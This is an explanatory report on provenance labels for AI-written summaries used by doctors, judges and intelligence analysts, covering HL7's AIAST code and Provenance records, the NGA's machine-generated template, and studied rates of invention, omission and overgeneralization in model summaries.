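# Provenance labels on AI summaries used in professional decisions

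## How AI summaries reach doctors, lawyers and analysts

An AI summary is a text that a language model writes to condense longer source material, such as a patient's chart, a trial transcript or a set of intelligence reports. It may also be called a brief, a chart review or an interview digest. Professionals use these summaries because the originals have become too long to read in the time available. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that clinical notes grew 60 percent longer over a decade and that clinicians spend more than five minutes reviewing one patient's chart.

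Professionals have long worked from summaries. Law clerks write memos for judges, and hospital doctors write discharge letters for family doctors who never saw the ward notes. Programs now write some of these summaries in seconds, and the reader may not know that a program wrote them. A provenance label is a mark that shows who or what wrote the text, which sources support it, or whether a person checked it. How a label could affect a decision depends on what happens to the information before it reaches the person deciding.

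### What a language model does when it summarizes

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a given text will continue. To produce a summary, software gives the model the source and an instruction, such as to summarize a patient's heart history for an emergency physician. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come first. The software picks a probable token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. A 200-word summary takes a few hundred of these steps.

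The program does not have to copy anything at any step. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) gives the standard distinction between extractive summaries, which copy segments of the source, and abstractive summaries, which rephrase it. Most early systems were extractive, while language models mostly write abstractive summaries. An extractive summary can mislead through what it leaves out, but each of its sentences appears in the source. An abstractive summary may contain new sentences, and the source makes the right word in them much more likely than the wrong one but does not rule out the wrong one. For example, "severe" and "moderate" can both fit the same place in a sentence about a diseased heart valve.

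Some of the difference between a summary and its source arises because a person or another piece of software first selects what the model receives. A long file may exceed the amount of text a model accepts at once. Retrieval software gets around this limit by searching the file for passages that match the user's question and passing only those to the model. Another method is to summarize each document and then summarize the summaries, but a fact lost at the first stage cannot come back at the second. The limit has risen a great deal. Kahl and colleagues contrast the 8,192 tokens of a tool they tested in 2024 with the 400,000 that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 accepts, though they add that longer inputs can sometimes introduce confusion.

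The position of a fact in the source also matters slightly. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries with the beginning, middle and end of their sources and found the closest match with the beginning. Average similarity ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and from 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle. When the software supplies several documents, their order affects the summary, according to *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025).

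The length of the source seems to matter more. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human and model summaries of scientific papers. The human summaries' lead in faithfulness to the source grew from 0.26 points for the shortest third of the papers to 0.57 for the longest third, and their lead in informativeness grew from 0.18 to 0.54. Professional files are usually long, so this result is the most relevant to them, although a trial record differs from a scientific paper.

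### From the source record to the decision

In professional work, a model summarizes a source record that somebody has written. A professional reads the summary and makes a decision, which the professional or a colleague writes down. That note becomes part of the source record, where the next summary may draw on it.

In an invented case that later sections also use, a patient's chart contains the entry "rash after amoxicillin in childhood, unconfirmed". An AI summary of the chart reads "penicillin allergy". The next doctor sees the summary and chooses a second-line antibiotic, which doctors keep for patients who cannot take the preferred drug.

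Each part of that summary has some basis in the original entry, since amoxicillin is a penicillin and a rash can be a symptom of a penicillin allergy. But the summary replaces one drug with a family of drugs and a symptom with a diagnosis, and it omits the word "unconfirmed". If the doctor had read the original entry, she might have made the same choice to be safe, but she might also have questioned the patient or ordered an allergy test. The summary gave her no reason to do either. If she then writes "penicillin-allergic" in her own note, that note will look like confirmation of the original entry.

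Kahl and colleagues studied a real example of this chain in medicine, a tool that the software company Epic had built into the electronic health record at UC San Diego Health. A physician picks notes from a list, and the tool sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4 with the same fixed instruction for every department. Ten physicians tried it on recent patient records in August and September 2024, before the hospital put it into use. In one case, a cardiology note recorded severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, but the summary listed it as moderate. The physician noticed the error during a trial that invited such comments. Kahl and colleagues warn that an error like this could lead a physician to choose the wrong treatment. The model dated from March 2023, so the case shows how an error can reach a physician but is a poor guide to how often current models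 make errors.

According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), clinicians are also moving from decision-maker to reviewer, because they now accept, reject or revise text they would once have written. This works only if they review consistently, and AHRQ doubts that they always do, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

The fullest account of use in law comes from Rodriguez (2025), a federal judge in Texas. *Judging AI* describes a voting-rights trial he presided over, with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He had the record loaded into Merlin, a document-review platform, and requested a summary of how curbside voting works in Texas. Within seconds, Merlin returned an answer drawn from several witnesses, with links to the testimony. Rodriguez used the answer as a starting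 point for finding evidence.

Rodriguez then had a model on the platform write 1,685 summaries covering everything in the collection and use them to draft a 12-page opinion on one of the legal claims. Only two or three of the pages were relevant. The draft applied the legal standard that the plaintiffs had proposed. Rodriguez had reached the same standard himself, but he suspected that the model used it only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. A second, much more detailed prompt, limited to findings of fact, gave results he called impressive. He ran both drafting tests after his chambers had published its own findings, so neither draft could influence the ruling.

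Martin, writing under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence in *AI and expertise* as a form of delegation in which decision-makers leave observation and interpretation to a service that can go where they cannot. A policymaker who wants to know what another government is deliberating reads an analyst's interpretation of a source's report. AI now adds another step between the source and the policymaker. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) covers an April speech in which the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI tools would help analysts draft key judgments and would triage and flag trends for them to review. Triage sorts material by urgency or importance, so such a tool affects what an analyst reads first, or at all. Ellis also said that in the previous year the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the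 first time.

Models have also begun to write new entries in the medical record. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes an April 2025 test at a Dutch academic hospital. Eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a physician and one by AI, without knowing which was which. The two sets received the same total score, though the clinicians found the AI versions less complete. The San Diego tool's input includes discharge summaries, so a hospital that used both kinds of tool would be giving one model's output to another as source material.

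### How many professionals use them

Estimates of AI use vary widely with the question asked. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, 112 of whom answered. Of those who answered, 61.6 percent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily. According to the legal news site LawNext, 7.3 percent of the judges, or eight people, use AI to summarize text or audio.

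That number probably understates how often judges read AI summaries. Another 15.5 percent reported using AI to review documents, which includes asking questions about them, and 30.0 percent used it for legal research. Either task can give the judge a condensed answer to read. Judges also read what their clerks write, and several told the researchers they did not know whether or how their staff used AI. Some judges seem to regard summarizing as the safe use of AI. One permits AI in chambers only within legal research tools and "only to summarize voluminous materials". The survey has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and interest in AI may have affected who replied.

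The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted in January and February, found that 28 percent of physicians used AI to generate chart summaries, up from 12 percent in 2024. It also found that 39 percent used AI to summarize medical research and standards of care, up from 13 percent. The association's headline figure of 81 percent includes 9 percent who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered; 72 percent reported at least one use in their own work. Taken at face value, physicians are nearly four times as likely to summarize charts with AI as federal judges are to summarize case material. However, the two surveys worded their questions differently, and physicians often find the tool already installed in their record system.

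Doctors use AI for summaries when it is available to them. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how 28 physicians at a Brussels hospital had an AI assistant inside the health record for a month. About 64 percent used it daily, and summarizing was among the most common tasks.

Doctors' general use of AI has kept growing since the medical association's survey. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reports a November survey by Doximity, an online professional network for physicians, in which more than half said they used AI every day. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence, a clinical information platform, had 703,265 monthly users in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024. Neither figure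 separates summaries from other uses. There is no comparable public count for intelligence analysts, only statements such as Ellis's that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025.

### Why the reader of a summary needs provenance

Provenance is the history of a piece of information: its sources, who or what transformed it, and who checked it. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines the term similarly and adds that this history is used to judge whether the information is reliable. In the invented case, the provenance of "penicillin allergy" is roughly that someone reported a childhood rash, a clinician entered it in the chart with a note of doubt, a model shortened the entry, and nobody compared the result with the chart.

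Any reader can use the history of a claim, but an original record already shows much of it. The chart entry on the childhood rash has a date, an author, a place among other entries and, in this case, the word "unconfirmed". A summary can present the rash and last week's blood test in the same tone. Rodriguez's article contains a small real example, a lightly edited answer from Merlin about curbside voting. It includes the statement that the security of curbside voting "is considered to be on par" with that of voting inside the polling place. The citation leads to six lines of a single witness's deposition. Without it, a reader could mistake one person's testimony for general opinion.

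A summary that lists a "penicillin allergy" can also be wrong in more than one way. The original report of the rash may have been mistaken, or the model may have altered it. The reader can't tell which from those two words, and would need an allergy test to check for the first error and the patient's chart to check for the second.

Kahl and colleagues point out that missing information is harder to detect than invented information, because readers can at least see an invented statement and doubt it. One physician in their trial complained that the length limit had restricted a summary to two notes. A colleague who did not know about the limit could have thought the summary covered the whole chart.

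The original record isn't fully reliable either. A chart entry already condenses what a patient or parent told a clinician, and a human assistant can drop the word "unconfirmed" as easily as a model can. The need for provenance therefore predates AI, but it grows each time information is condensed without the reader seeing it happen. It is most pressing for someone like Martin's policymaker, who cannot check the original. The doctor can open the chart, but that takes several minutes, so she needs provenance to give her a reason to check this entry rather than another.

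## What a provenance label can say

In the invented case, a model turned "rash after amoxicillin in childhood, unconfirmed" into "penicillin allergy". If the hospital labeled that summary "Written by AI", the label would be true, but the doctor still would not know which chart entry the allergy came from, how the model had changed that entry, or whether anyone had compared the summary with it.

Each of those gaps needs a different kind of label. An authorship label states whether AI, a person or both wrote a text. A source link connects one claim to the passage that supports it. A record of transformation lists what the model received and what the software did with it. Review status shows whether a person checked the text, and what they checked it against. The table gives an accurate label of each kind for the invented summary.

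| Kind of label | Accurate wording for "penicillin allergy" | What the doctor still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship label | "Written by AI" | Where the claim came from |
| Source link | "Chart entry: rash after amoxicillin in childhood, unconfirmed" | Whether another entry, such as an allergy test, contradicts it |
| Record of transformation | "The hospital's model summarized 12 notes, using the standard instruction" | Which note mentions the allergy, and that the word "unconfirmed" is missing |
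| Review status | "Nobody has checked this summary against the chart" | Whether it contains an error |

The source link helps most here, because a doctor who follows it sees the word "unconfirmed" at once. The record of transformation describes a procedure, not its result, so it would not show her the missing word. It would be more useful to a software maintainer who wants to know why the word disappeared. None of the four labels can show whether the patient is allergic.

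A summary's provenance can also be good in one respect and poor in another. For example, a summary written by a person may cite nothing, while one written by a model may have a link after every claim. A summary can also be wrong even if all four of its labels are accurate.

### The "machine-generated" intelligence template

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyzes satellite images and related data for the military and the government. In June 2025, its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a template the agency puts around intelligence products made by AI. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the template carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth said readers up to the president needed to know that a product "has not been touched by human hands" so they could assess it and ask further questions.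 He suggested that no other US intelligence agency routinely used such a label.

The words on the template are an authorship label. Whitworth's explanation adds a review status, because saying that nobody has touched a product implies that nobody has checked it.

The template also includes a matrix that shows whether a machine disseminated or exploited the image. Exploitation is the intelligence term for extracting information from an image. For example, a program might count the aircraft on a runway, or it might only send out a count that an analyst had made. A reader who doubts the count would want to know which happened. Software fills in the matrix from information included in the product, so the label is machine-generated too.

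The phrase about human hands does not fit every case in the matrix. If an analyst counted the aircraft and a program only distributed the result, a person touched the product. Whitworth's phrase "100 percent machine-generated" would be accurate only where machines did both the counting and the distribution. He also said people may need to double-check a model's output in areas such as targeting and warning. A product that someone had checked would need yet another label.

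An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the agency could not release an image of the template or the full text of its disclosures, so outsiders can't tell whether the template handles all of this well or whether it identifies the source images. The template may also have changed since then. Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026) reports that the agency's new director has announced a framework that will cover AI governance.

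### The AIAST code in health records

Health records move between the computer systems of hospitals, clinics and insurers, so both software and people need to be able to read a label on them. HL7 International, a standards organization for health data, publishes a widely used format for exchanging these records, called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR divides a record into units called resources, such as a lab result, a procedure or a diagnostic report. *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft guide from HL7, explains how to mark resources that AI has produced or altered, and lists summarizing clinical notes as one example of AI use.

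The basic label is a code, AIAST, which stands for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". It goes in a field called meta.security at the top of the resource, where any program can find it without knowing what type of resource it is reading. The field may seem an odd place for it, but HL7 treats the integrity of data, including its reliability and provenance, as part of security. If software stored the invented allergy as a resource of its own, the labeled record would look roughly like this:

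```
{
  "resourceType": "AllergyIntolerance",
  "id": "example",
  "meta": {
    "security": [
      {
        "code": "AIAST",
        "display": "Artificial Intelligence asserted"
      }
    ]
  },
  "code": { "text": "Penicillin allergy" }
}
```

A complete record would also identify the patient and the list that the code comes from, among other things.

The AIAST code shows that AI had some part in the resource, but not how large a part, which model was involved or whether a clinician reviewed the output. HL7 defines AI broadly, as any computer logic that handles health data in a way that might affect confidence in it. The same code could therefore appear on a summary that a language model wrote and on a note in which a program had only identified the medical terms.

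Software can narrow the label to one element, meaning one field of a resource. In HL7's example, only the conclusion of a diagnostic report and its diagnostic code come from AI, so the software attaches AIAST to those two fields. It also adds another code at the top of the resource to alert other programs to the labels further down. AIAST stays at the top as well, so a program that reads only the top can't distinguish this report from one that AI wrote entirely. An element label also covers its whole field, so if a hospital stores a summary as one block of text, the block gets one label even if a doctor wrote half of it.

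The label is also only a declaration by the system that creates the resource. HL7's guide does not cover detecting AI use. If a doctor pastes a chatbot's answer into a note, the record system may be unable to detect it, and the note will carry no code. The AIAST code is good evidence that AI was involved, but even in a hospital that follows the guide, a missing code is weaker evidence that AI was not.

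### The separate Provenance record

The guide uses a separate resource called Provenance for anything beyond the fact that AI was involved. If a doctor had checked the invented allergy, the main fields could read as follows.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| target | The "penicillin allergy" entry |
| occurred | November 3, 2026 |
| reason | AIAST |
| agent (author) | The summarizing model, with its version and manufacturer |
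| agent (verifier) | Dr. Adams |
| entity | The instruction that the model received |
| entity | The 12 chart notes that the model received |
| entity | The model card, a document describing how the model works and what it was trained on |

In the San Diego case where a length limit restricted the summary to two notes, a Provenance record would have listed those two notes. *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) proposes a similar record for literature reviews, in which scientists who use AI would report the model version, the prompt and the type of input.

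Recording the model also lets a hospital trace errors later. If it learns that one version tends to drop words such as "unconfirmed", it can search for everything that version wrote. HL7's sample data includes a second, unrelated AI system to show that such a search excludes other systems' work. With only AIAST codes, the hospital would have to recheck every resource that any AI had created or changed.

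The record has two gaps that matter for summaries. It lists the notes that the model received but not which of them supports a given claim, so it does not replace a source link. Software could add such links. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) describes an August 2026 meeting at which Sam Schifman, who works on the guide, said that references to exact passages belong in the Provenance record. The record can also name Dr. Adams as the verifier, but the fields that HL7 describes do not include one for what she compared the summary with. The 12 notes are the model's inputs, and she may have opened none of them. A hospital could record what she checked by creating a second Provenance record for the review alone, listing only the notes she opened.

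Programs can also miss the Provenance record. The record points to the allergy entry, but the entry doesn't point back, so a program has to search for the record. John Moehrke, another of the guide's contributors, wrote in *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025) that people at a testing event had found Provenance hard to work with. He considers this a matter of education, and suggests using the AIAST code as a signal that a search is worthwhile.

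### What the guide requires, and its status

Under the current text, HL7 requires AIAST on every resource that AI has influenced. The Provenance record is optional unless a hospital's policy, a regulation or another standard requires it. HL7 therefore warns software developers not to treat a missing Provenance record as a sign that AI was not involved.

The requirement to label is new. A draft from July 2026 let developers use Provenance alone, because HL7 thought labels might have "adverse effects" in some uses. At the August meeting, Moehrke argued that the label should be compulsory, because without a guaranteed label, a system has to check for a Provenance record every time. Health Samurai reports that nearly everyone in the group's online discussion agreed with him.

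HL7's list of changes since the ballot, the formal vote on the draft, includes the compulsory label and the removal of some experimental codes. The July draft had offered these codes as a way to add context that AIAST lacks, such as a clinician's review. The compulsory part of the guide is now simpler and more consistent, but review status appears only in the optional part. A hospital can therefore follow the guide fully without giving its doctors a way to tell a checked summary from an unchecked one.

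The guide is not yet an official standard. HL7 put version 1.0.0 to a ballot in January 2026, and in August the group was still working through the comments and had not ruled out another ballot. By late November the working text was labeled "STU 1" (first standard for trial use), but HL7 still described it as "not an authorized publication". The plain-language summary on its front page was a placeholder.

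About ten doctors in two German practices already use a product that Malte Sussdorff, a software engineer, built using the guide. Software transcribes speech and replaces identifying details, a language model turns the text into suggested record entries, and a doctor approves them. The product then saves each entry with a Provenance record. Sussdorff told the August meeting that the implementation had taken about a day, so the fuller record need not take long to add. His product did not yet use AIAST, which the current text requires, but he began adding it during the meeting. He is also building a display that puts an "AI assisted" mark beside each field that AI has contributed to. A doctor can click the mark to see the Provenance record.

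### Hard cases of mixed authorship

"AI assisted" means different things in different sources. Sussdorff's product uses it for an entry that a model suggests and a doctor approves. Moehrke's article calls that "AI-recommended" and keeps "AI-assisted" for data that a person mainly wrote. *AI Content Disclosure for HTML*, a draft standard for web pages from the W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group, uses "ai-assisted" to mean that a person reviewed the text. Search Engine Journal explains that label as human writing that AI has edited or refined. It explains "ai-generated" as AI writing "with human prompting and/or review", so a reader who sees that label can't tell whether anyone checked the text or only asked for it.

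These categories combine authorship with review, and a single word can't describe both accurately. In the cases below, it works better to state who did what in a sentence or two.

Suppose Dr. Adams changes "moderate" to "severe" in an AI summary of a heart patient's chart and leaves the other 200 words alone. AIAST still applies, and her name alone would be a false authorship label. It is harder to tell from her edit how much she reviewed. She may have compared every line with the chart and found one error, or she may have happened to remember this patient's valve. The number of words she changed doesn't show which, though the type of change is slightly more informative. The W3C group notes that the European Commission, in interpreting an exception to one of its disclosure rules, does not count correcting spelling or grammar as human review. Correcting the severity of a disease is more substantial,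 but it is still evidence about only one claim. If Dr. Adams checked nothing else, an accurate label would read: "AI wrote this summary. Dr. Adams corrected the severity of the valve disease from the cardiology note and did not check the rest."

An AI may also shorten a summary that a person wrote. Suppose Dr. Brown writes a two-page discharge letter and software cuts it to five lines for the patient's family doctor. Even if the software only deletes sentences, so that every remaining word is Dr. Brown's, the result should not carry her name alone, because the software determined what was left out. It might keep "stop the blood thinner after six weeks" and delete the next sentence, an instruction to order a scan first. The label should read: "AI shortened this from Dr. Brown's discharge letter of March 4. Dr. Brown has not seen the short version." The short version should link to the letter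 as its source. The letter is also a summary, so a family doctor who wants to verify a blood test would need the lab report.

When an AI summarizes notes that AI also wrote, the label "Written by AI" is true but omits the origin of the notes. Source links can make matters worse by appearing to confirm an error. If the first model wrongly wrote "penicillin allergy" in a discharge summary and the second model copied it, the link will lead to a passage that supports the claim. To find the error, the reader would have to trace the claim back to an earlier entry about a childhood rash. A more complete label might read: "AI summarized 12 notes. AI drafted five of them, and a doctor checked two of those five against the patient's record."

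The HL7 guide does not yet cover this case. At the August meeting Gino Canessa, a software engineer at Microsoft, described a phone call that AI transcribes, extracts data from and uses to fill in a form. He said each of the three steps would need its own Provenance record. Moehrke replied that the guide did not address chains of AI systems, and said he would add a note that they were out of scope for this version. Sussdorff's product already does something similar. It saves the transcript as a separate resource, with its own label and Provenance record, before the language model uses it. Records like these would let a program trace a claim back one step at a time. A doctor is unlikely to read three of them for one entry, so software would have to condense them into a line like the one above, and that summary could also contain mistakes.

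Finally, a person may approve a summary without opening the source. "Reviewed by Dr. Chen" would then be true, because she read the summary and clicked a button, but misleading, because most readers would assume that she had compared it with the source. HL7's July draft suggested that users might rely on AI results "with less scrutiny" once a person had verified them. That is reasonable if the person opened the chart, but otherwise the label could lead the next doctor to skip a check that nobody has made.

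The proposed web labels have the same weakness. According to the minutes of a March discussion at W3C (2026), an automatically generated summary would be labeled "autonomous" if no person had reviewed it. One click of approval could be enough to change the label to "ai-generated".

The HL7 project's own files contain an example of an incomplete review status. The change history for a list of AI device types lists GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, as the author and Moehrke as the verifier, but it doesn't record what Moehrke checked the list against. That omission matters little for a list of codes, which may have no single source to compare it with. But the source for a patient's summary is the chart, and the next reader mainly wants to know whether the verifier opened it.

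Few doctors would volunteer that they approved a summary without opening the chart, but a record system could add this information to the label by logging which notes a user opens. A doctor can open a note without reading it, so the label should include only what the system logged: "Dr. Chen approved this summary on November 5. She had opened two of its 12 source notes."

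## What a summary leaves out or changes

A log of opened notes shows that Dr. Chen looked at the source, but not whether she noticed where the summary differed from it. A distortion is any difference in meaning between a summary and its source, and there are five kinds: invention, omission, lost uncertainty, widened scope and changed emphasis. Researchers have measured all five to some extent, though mostly on models that are now old.

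### Five kinds of distortion

The chart entry "rash after amoxicillin in childhood, unconfirmed" is short enough to show each kind separately.

| Distortion | Difference from the source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A statement that the source does not support | "Rash and trouble breathing after amoxicillin in childhood, unconfirmed" |
| Omission | A missing fact that matters to the reader | No mention of the rash |
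| Lost uncertainty | A doubtful statement presented as settled | "Rash after amoxicillin in childhood" |
| Widened scope | A claim about more people, things or times than the source covers | "Rash after penicillins in childhood, unconfirmed" |
| Changed emphasis | The same facts, with different prominence | The rash comes first, ahead of the patient's heart disease |

Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is a distortion only if the missing fact could matter to the reader. A doctor about to prescribe an antibiotic needs to know about a patient's rash, while a physiotherapist probably doesn't.

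One phrase can contain several distortions. "Penicillin allergy" combines widened scope, lost uncertainty and an invented diagnosis. By this definition, the San Diego summary that listed a severe valve disease as moderate also contained an invention. Some researchers would call that an inaccuracy and count it separately, which is one reason error rates from different studies are hard to compare.

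A reader who has only the summary can sometimes spot an invented detail because it conflicts with another detail, but a plausible invention has no such conflict to reveal it. For example, "trouble breathing after amoxicillin" would look odd if the summary also included a note that the patient took amoxicillin last year without problems.

The other four are harder to spot. An omission usually leaves no trace, and a source link can't reveal it because there is no sentence to attach the link to. Fixed headings help a little, since a blank under "Allergies" might prompt a question. Lost doubt is also hard to notice, because "Rash after amoxicillin in childhood" reads the same whether or not the chart expressed doubt. A sweeping claim without numbers or dates may make a careful reader suspicious, but only the source shows how narrow the original claim was. Readers also need the source to detect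 a change in emphasis, because the summary doesn't show what the source put first.

### Inventions and omissions in clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted inventions and omissions in AI-written clinical notes, sentence by sentence. They worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes, and used a 2023 version of GPT-4. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultation transcripts in each, and most experiments varied the prompt or the steps for producing a note. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

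| | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of inventions) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Average errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |

The two error rates have different denominators, so comparing them directly understates how much more common omissions were. A typical note had nearly four omissions, while fewer than half the notes can have contained an invention. Each invention was more likely than an omission to be major, as Asgari and colleagues stress, but major omissions still outnumbered major inventions by more than three to one. About a third of the major omissions concerned the patient's background, which includes past illnesses, medications and allergies.

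Nearly a third of the inventions were negations, in which the note contradicted the consultation. Asgari and colleagues consider these the most worrying, because a reader without the transcript may be unable to tell which version is true. Major inventions were most common in the plan, the part of a note that lists next steps for colleagues and the patient.

The rate of 1.47 percent is also low for the field. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who test medical summaries, gives a range of published rates from 1.47 to 61.6 percent.

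### The chance of an invention in a whole note

Doctors read notes rather than single sentences, so they need to know how likely a note is to contain at least one invention. If each sentence has a 1.47 percent chance of containing one, it has a 98.53 percent chance of being free of them. Suppose also that sentences are independent, meaning that an invention in one makes an invention in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a 20-sentence note has at least one invention is then:

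1 − 0.9853²⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.74 = 0.26

About 26 percent of such notes would contain an invention. Major inventions appeared in 0.65 percent of sentences, so by the same calculation about 12 percent of the notes would contain one.

Sentences in a note are probably not independent, however. Because a model builds on its own earlier words, an invented diagnosis can lead to an invented treatment. The prompt also affects every sentence. In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues had the model list facts from the transcript and then write the note from that list. They expected this to make the notes more precise, but the 25 notes contained 54 inventions, more than a quarter of all those in the study. Another experiment with a fixed output format and detailed style rules produced only three.

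If inventions cluster in this way, fewer notes contain any, but the affected notes contain more of them. At a rate of 1.47 percent per sentence, a twenty-sentence note contains an average of 0.29 inventions. If no note had more than one, 29 percent of notes would be affected. If inventions always came in threes, only about 10 percent would be. The estimate of 26 percent is therefore close to the maximum for this average. Clustering also gives a doctor who finds one invention good reason to check the rest of the note.

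A hospital would learn more from the rate for its own tool and prompt than from an average over 18 experiments. With the prompt that produced three fabrications, at most 12 percent of the notes contained one.

### Comparison with summaries by physicians

Human summaries contain errors too, so a fair test has to check human and AI summaries against the same source. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) did this in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* for 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. For each stay, they took the narrative part of the physician's discharge summary and had GPT-4 Turbo write another from the same notes. Hospital physicians who did not know which was which then checked both against the full set of notes.

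| Average errors per narrative | AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The AI narratives had twice as many omissions as the physicians' narratives, while the small difference in hallucinations could be due to chance. The study defines hallucinations more narrowly than we defined inventions above, which would also include many of the inaccuracies. The physicians' narratives also contained a fair number of unsupported statements.

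In most other comparisons, models also left out more than people did. Notes that clinicians at Tortus AI wrote from consultation transcripts had fewer omissions than the AI notes but slightly more inventions. In the Dutch hospital test, the AI discharge summaries were less complete than the physicians' but about equally correct. Both reviewers trusted 95.5 percent of the physicians' summaries and 85.3 percent of the AI ones, according to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*. An earlier study, *Clinical Text Summarization*, found that models adapted to medical text made factual errors less often than human experts did.

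Such comparisons may overcount fabrications in human-written summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* points out that people often add outside context on purpose, and that scorers then treat it like a model's fabrication. Williams and colleagues similarly raise the possibility that a physician knew something about the patient that wasn't in the notes. A later reader can't find support for such a statement in the chart, but can at least ask the physician about it.

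Asgari and colleagues describe the error rates of their best prompts as "sub-human". For one prompt, they compare one major invention and ten major omissions across 25 AI notes with an earlier estimate of one error and four omissions per human note. But the human estimate doesn't separate major errors from minor ones. With minor omissions included, that prompt left out 3.4 facts per note, close to the human figure of four, and their other leading prompt left out 2.2. On these numbers, the AI notes still have an advantage, but it is much smaller than it first appears.

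The objection that most errors are minor has better support. In the Tortus AI study, about four in five errors were minor. Williams and colleagues' reviewers rated the potential harm of each error from 0 to 7, where 1 means mild distress or inconvenience, and the average was about 1.3 for both kinds of narrative. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* also found that the average error had a low potential for harm, based on 100 cases.

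But an average is a poor guide to the rare error that injures someone. In the San Francisco narratives, the reviewers found 11 errors that could cause permanent harm, six by AI and five by physicians. Ten of the 11 were omissions, the distortion that readers are least able to notice. The AI narratives also scored higher for overall harm, at 0.84 against 0.36, probably because they contained more errors. Yet the reviewers showed no clear preference between the two, so a hospital could miss the difference if it asked its doctors only which summaries they liked. Few other studies assess harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization, only one of which analyzed the risk to patients.

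### Widened scope in summaries of research

A trial covers particular patients for a particular time, but a summary can easily turn its result into a general truth. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested ten models on 200 abstracts from leading journals and some of the models on 100 full medical articles, for 4,900 summaries in total. They looked for three signs of a broader claim: a statement about a whole category with no number or group attached (a "generic"), such as "parental warmth is protective"; a change from past to present tense; and a finding reworded as a recommendation.

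Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already contained a broad claim by this standard. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one, first after a plain request and then after a prompt with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

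Asking for accuracy made the first three models worse. Across all the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested this way, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim. They compare the effect to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but did not test that explanation. Claude was the exception, and none of its versions differed significantly from the original abstracts in the overall comparison. Telling the models to work step by step made no significant difference overall.

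The errors also mostly made claims broader. After a plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the claims of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of three. Models did better at a temperature of zero, which makes their word choice as predictable as possible.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the result depends on what counts as an error. Peters and Chin-Yee used the abstract's wording as the standard, and abstracts in leading medical journals are unusually cautious. An article's discussion section often makes broader claims, and readers expect a summary to do some of that interpretation for them. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that they did not judge whether the broader claims were justified.

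Two of their examples show that some changes matter more than others. One abstract said that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 changed this to "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would make a worse decision because of that. Another abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", which drops the doses and the time limit and adds a claim about safety. Both summaries count as broad, so the 65 for ChatGPT-4o is not a count of misleading summaries.

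Grawitch's argument is weaker for professional readers. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries experts wrote for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts did not significantly broaden the articles' claims, while the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. A summary can therefore be useful to doctors without broadening an article's claims. This comparison did not include Claude, and writers in a university press office might have been less careful than the experts.

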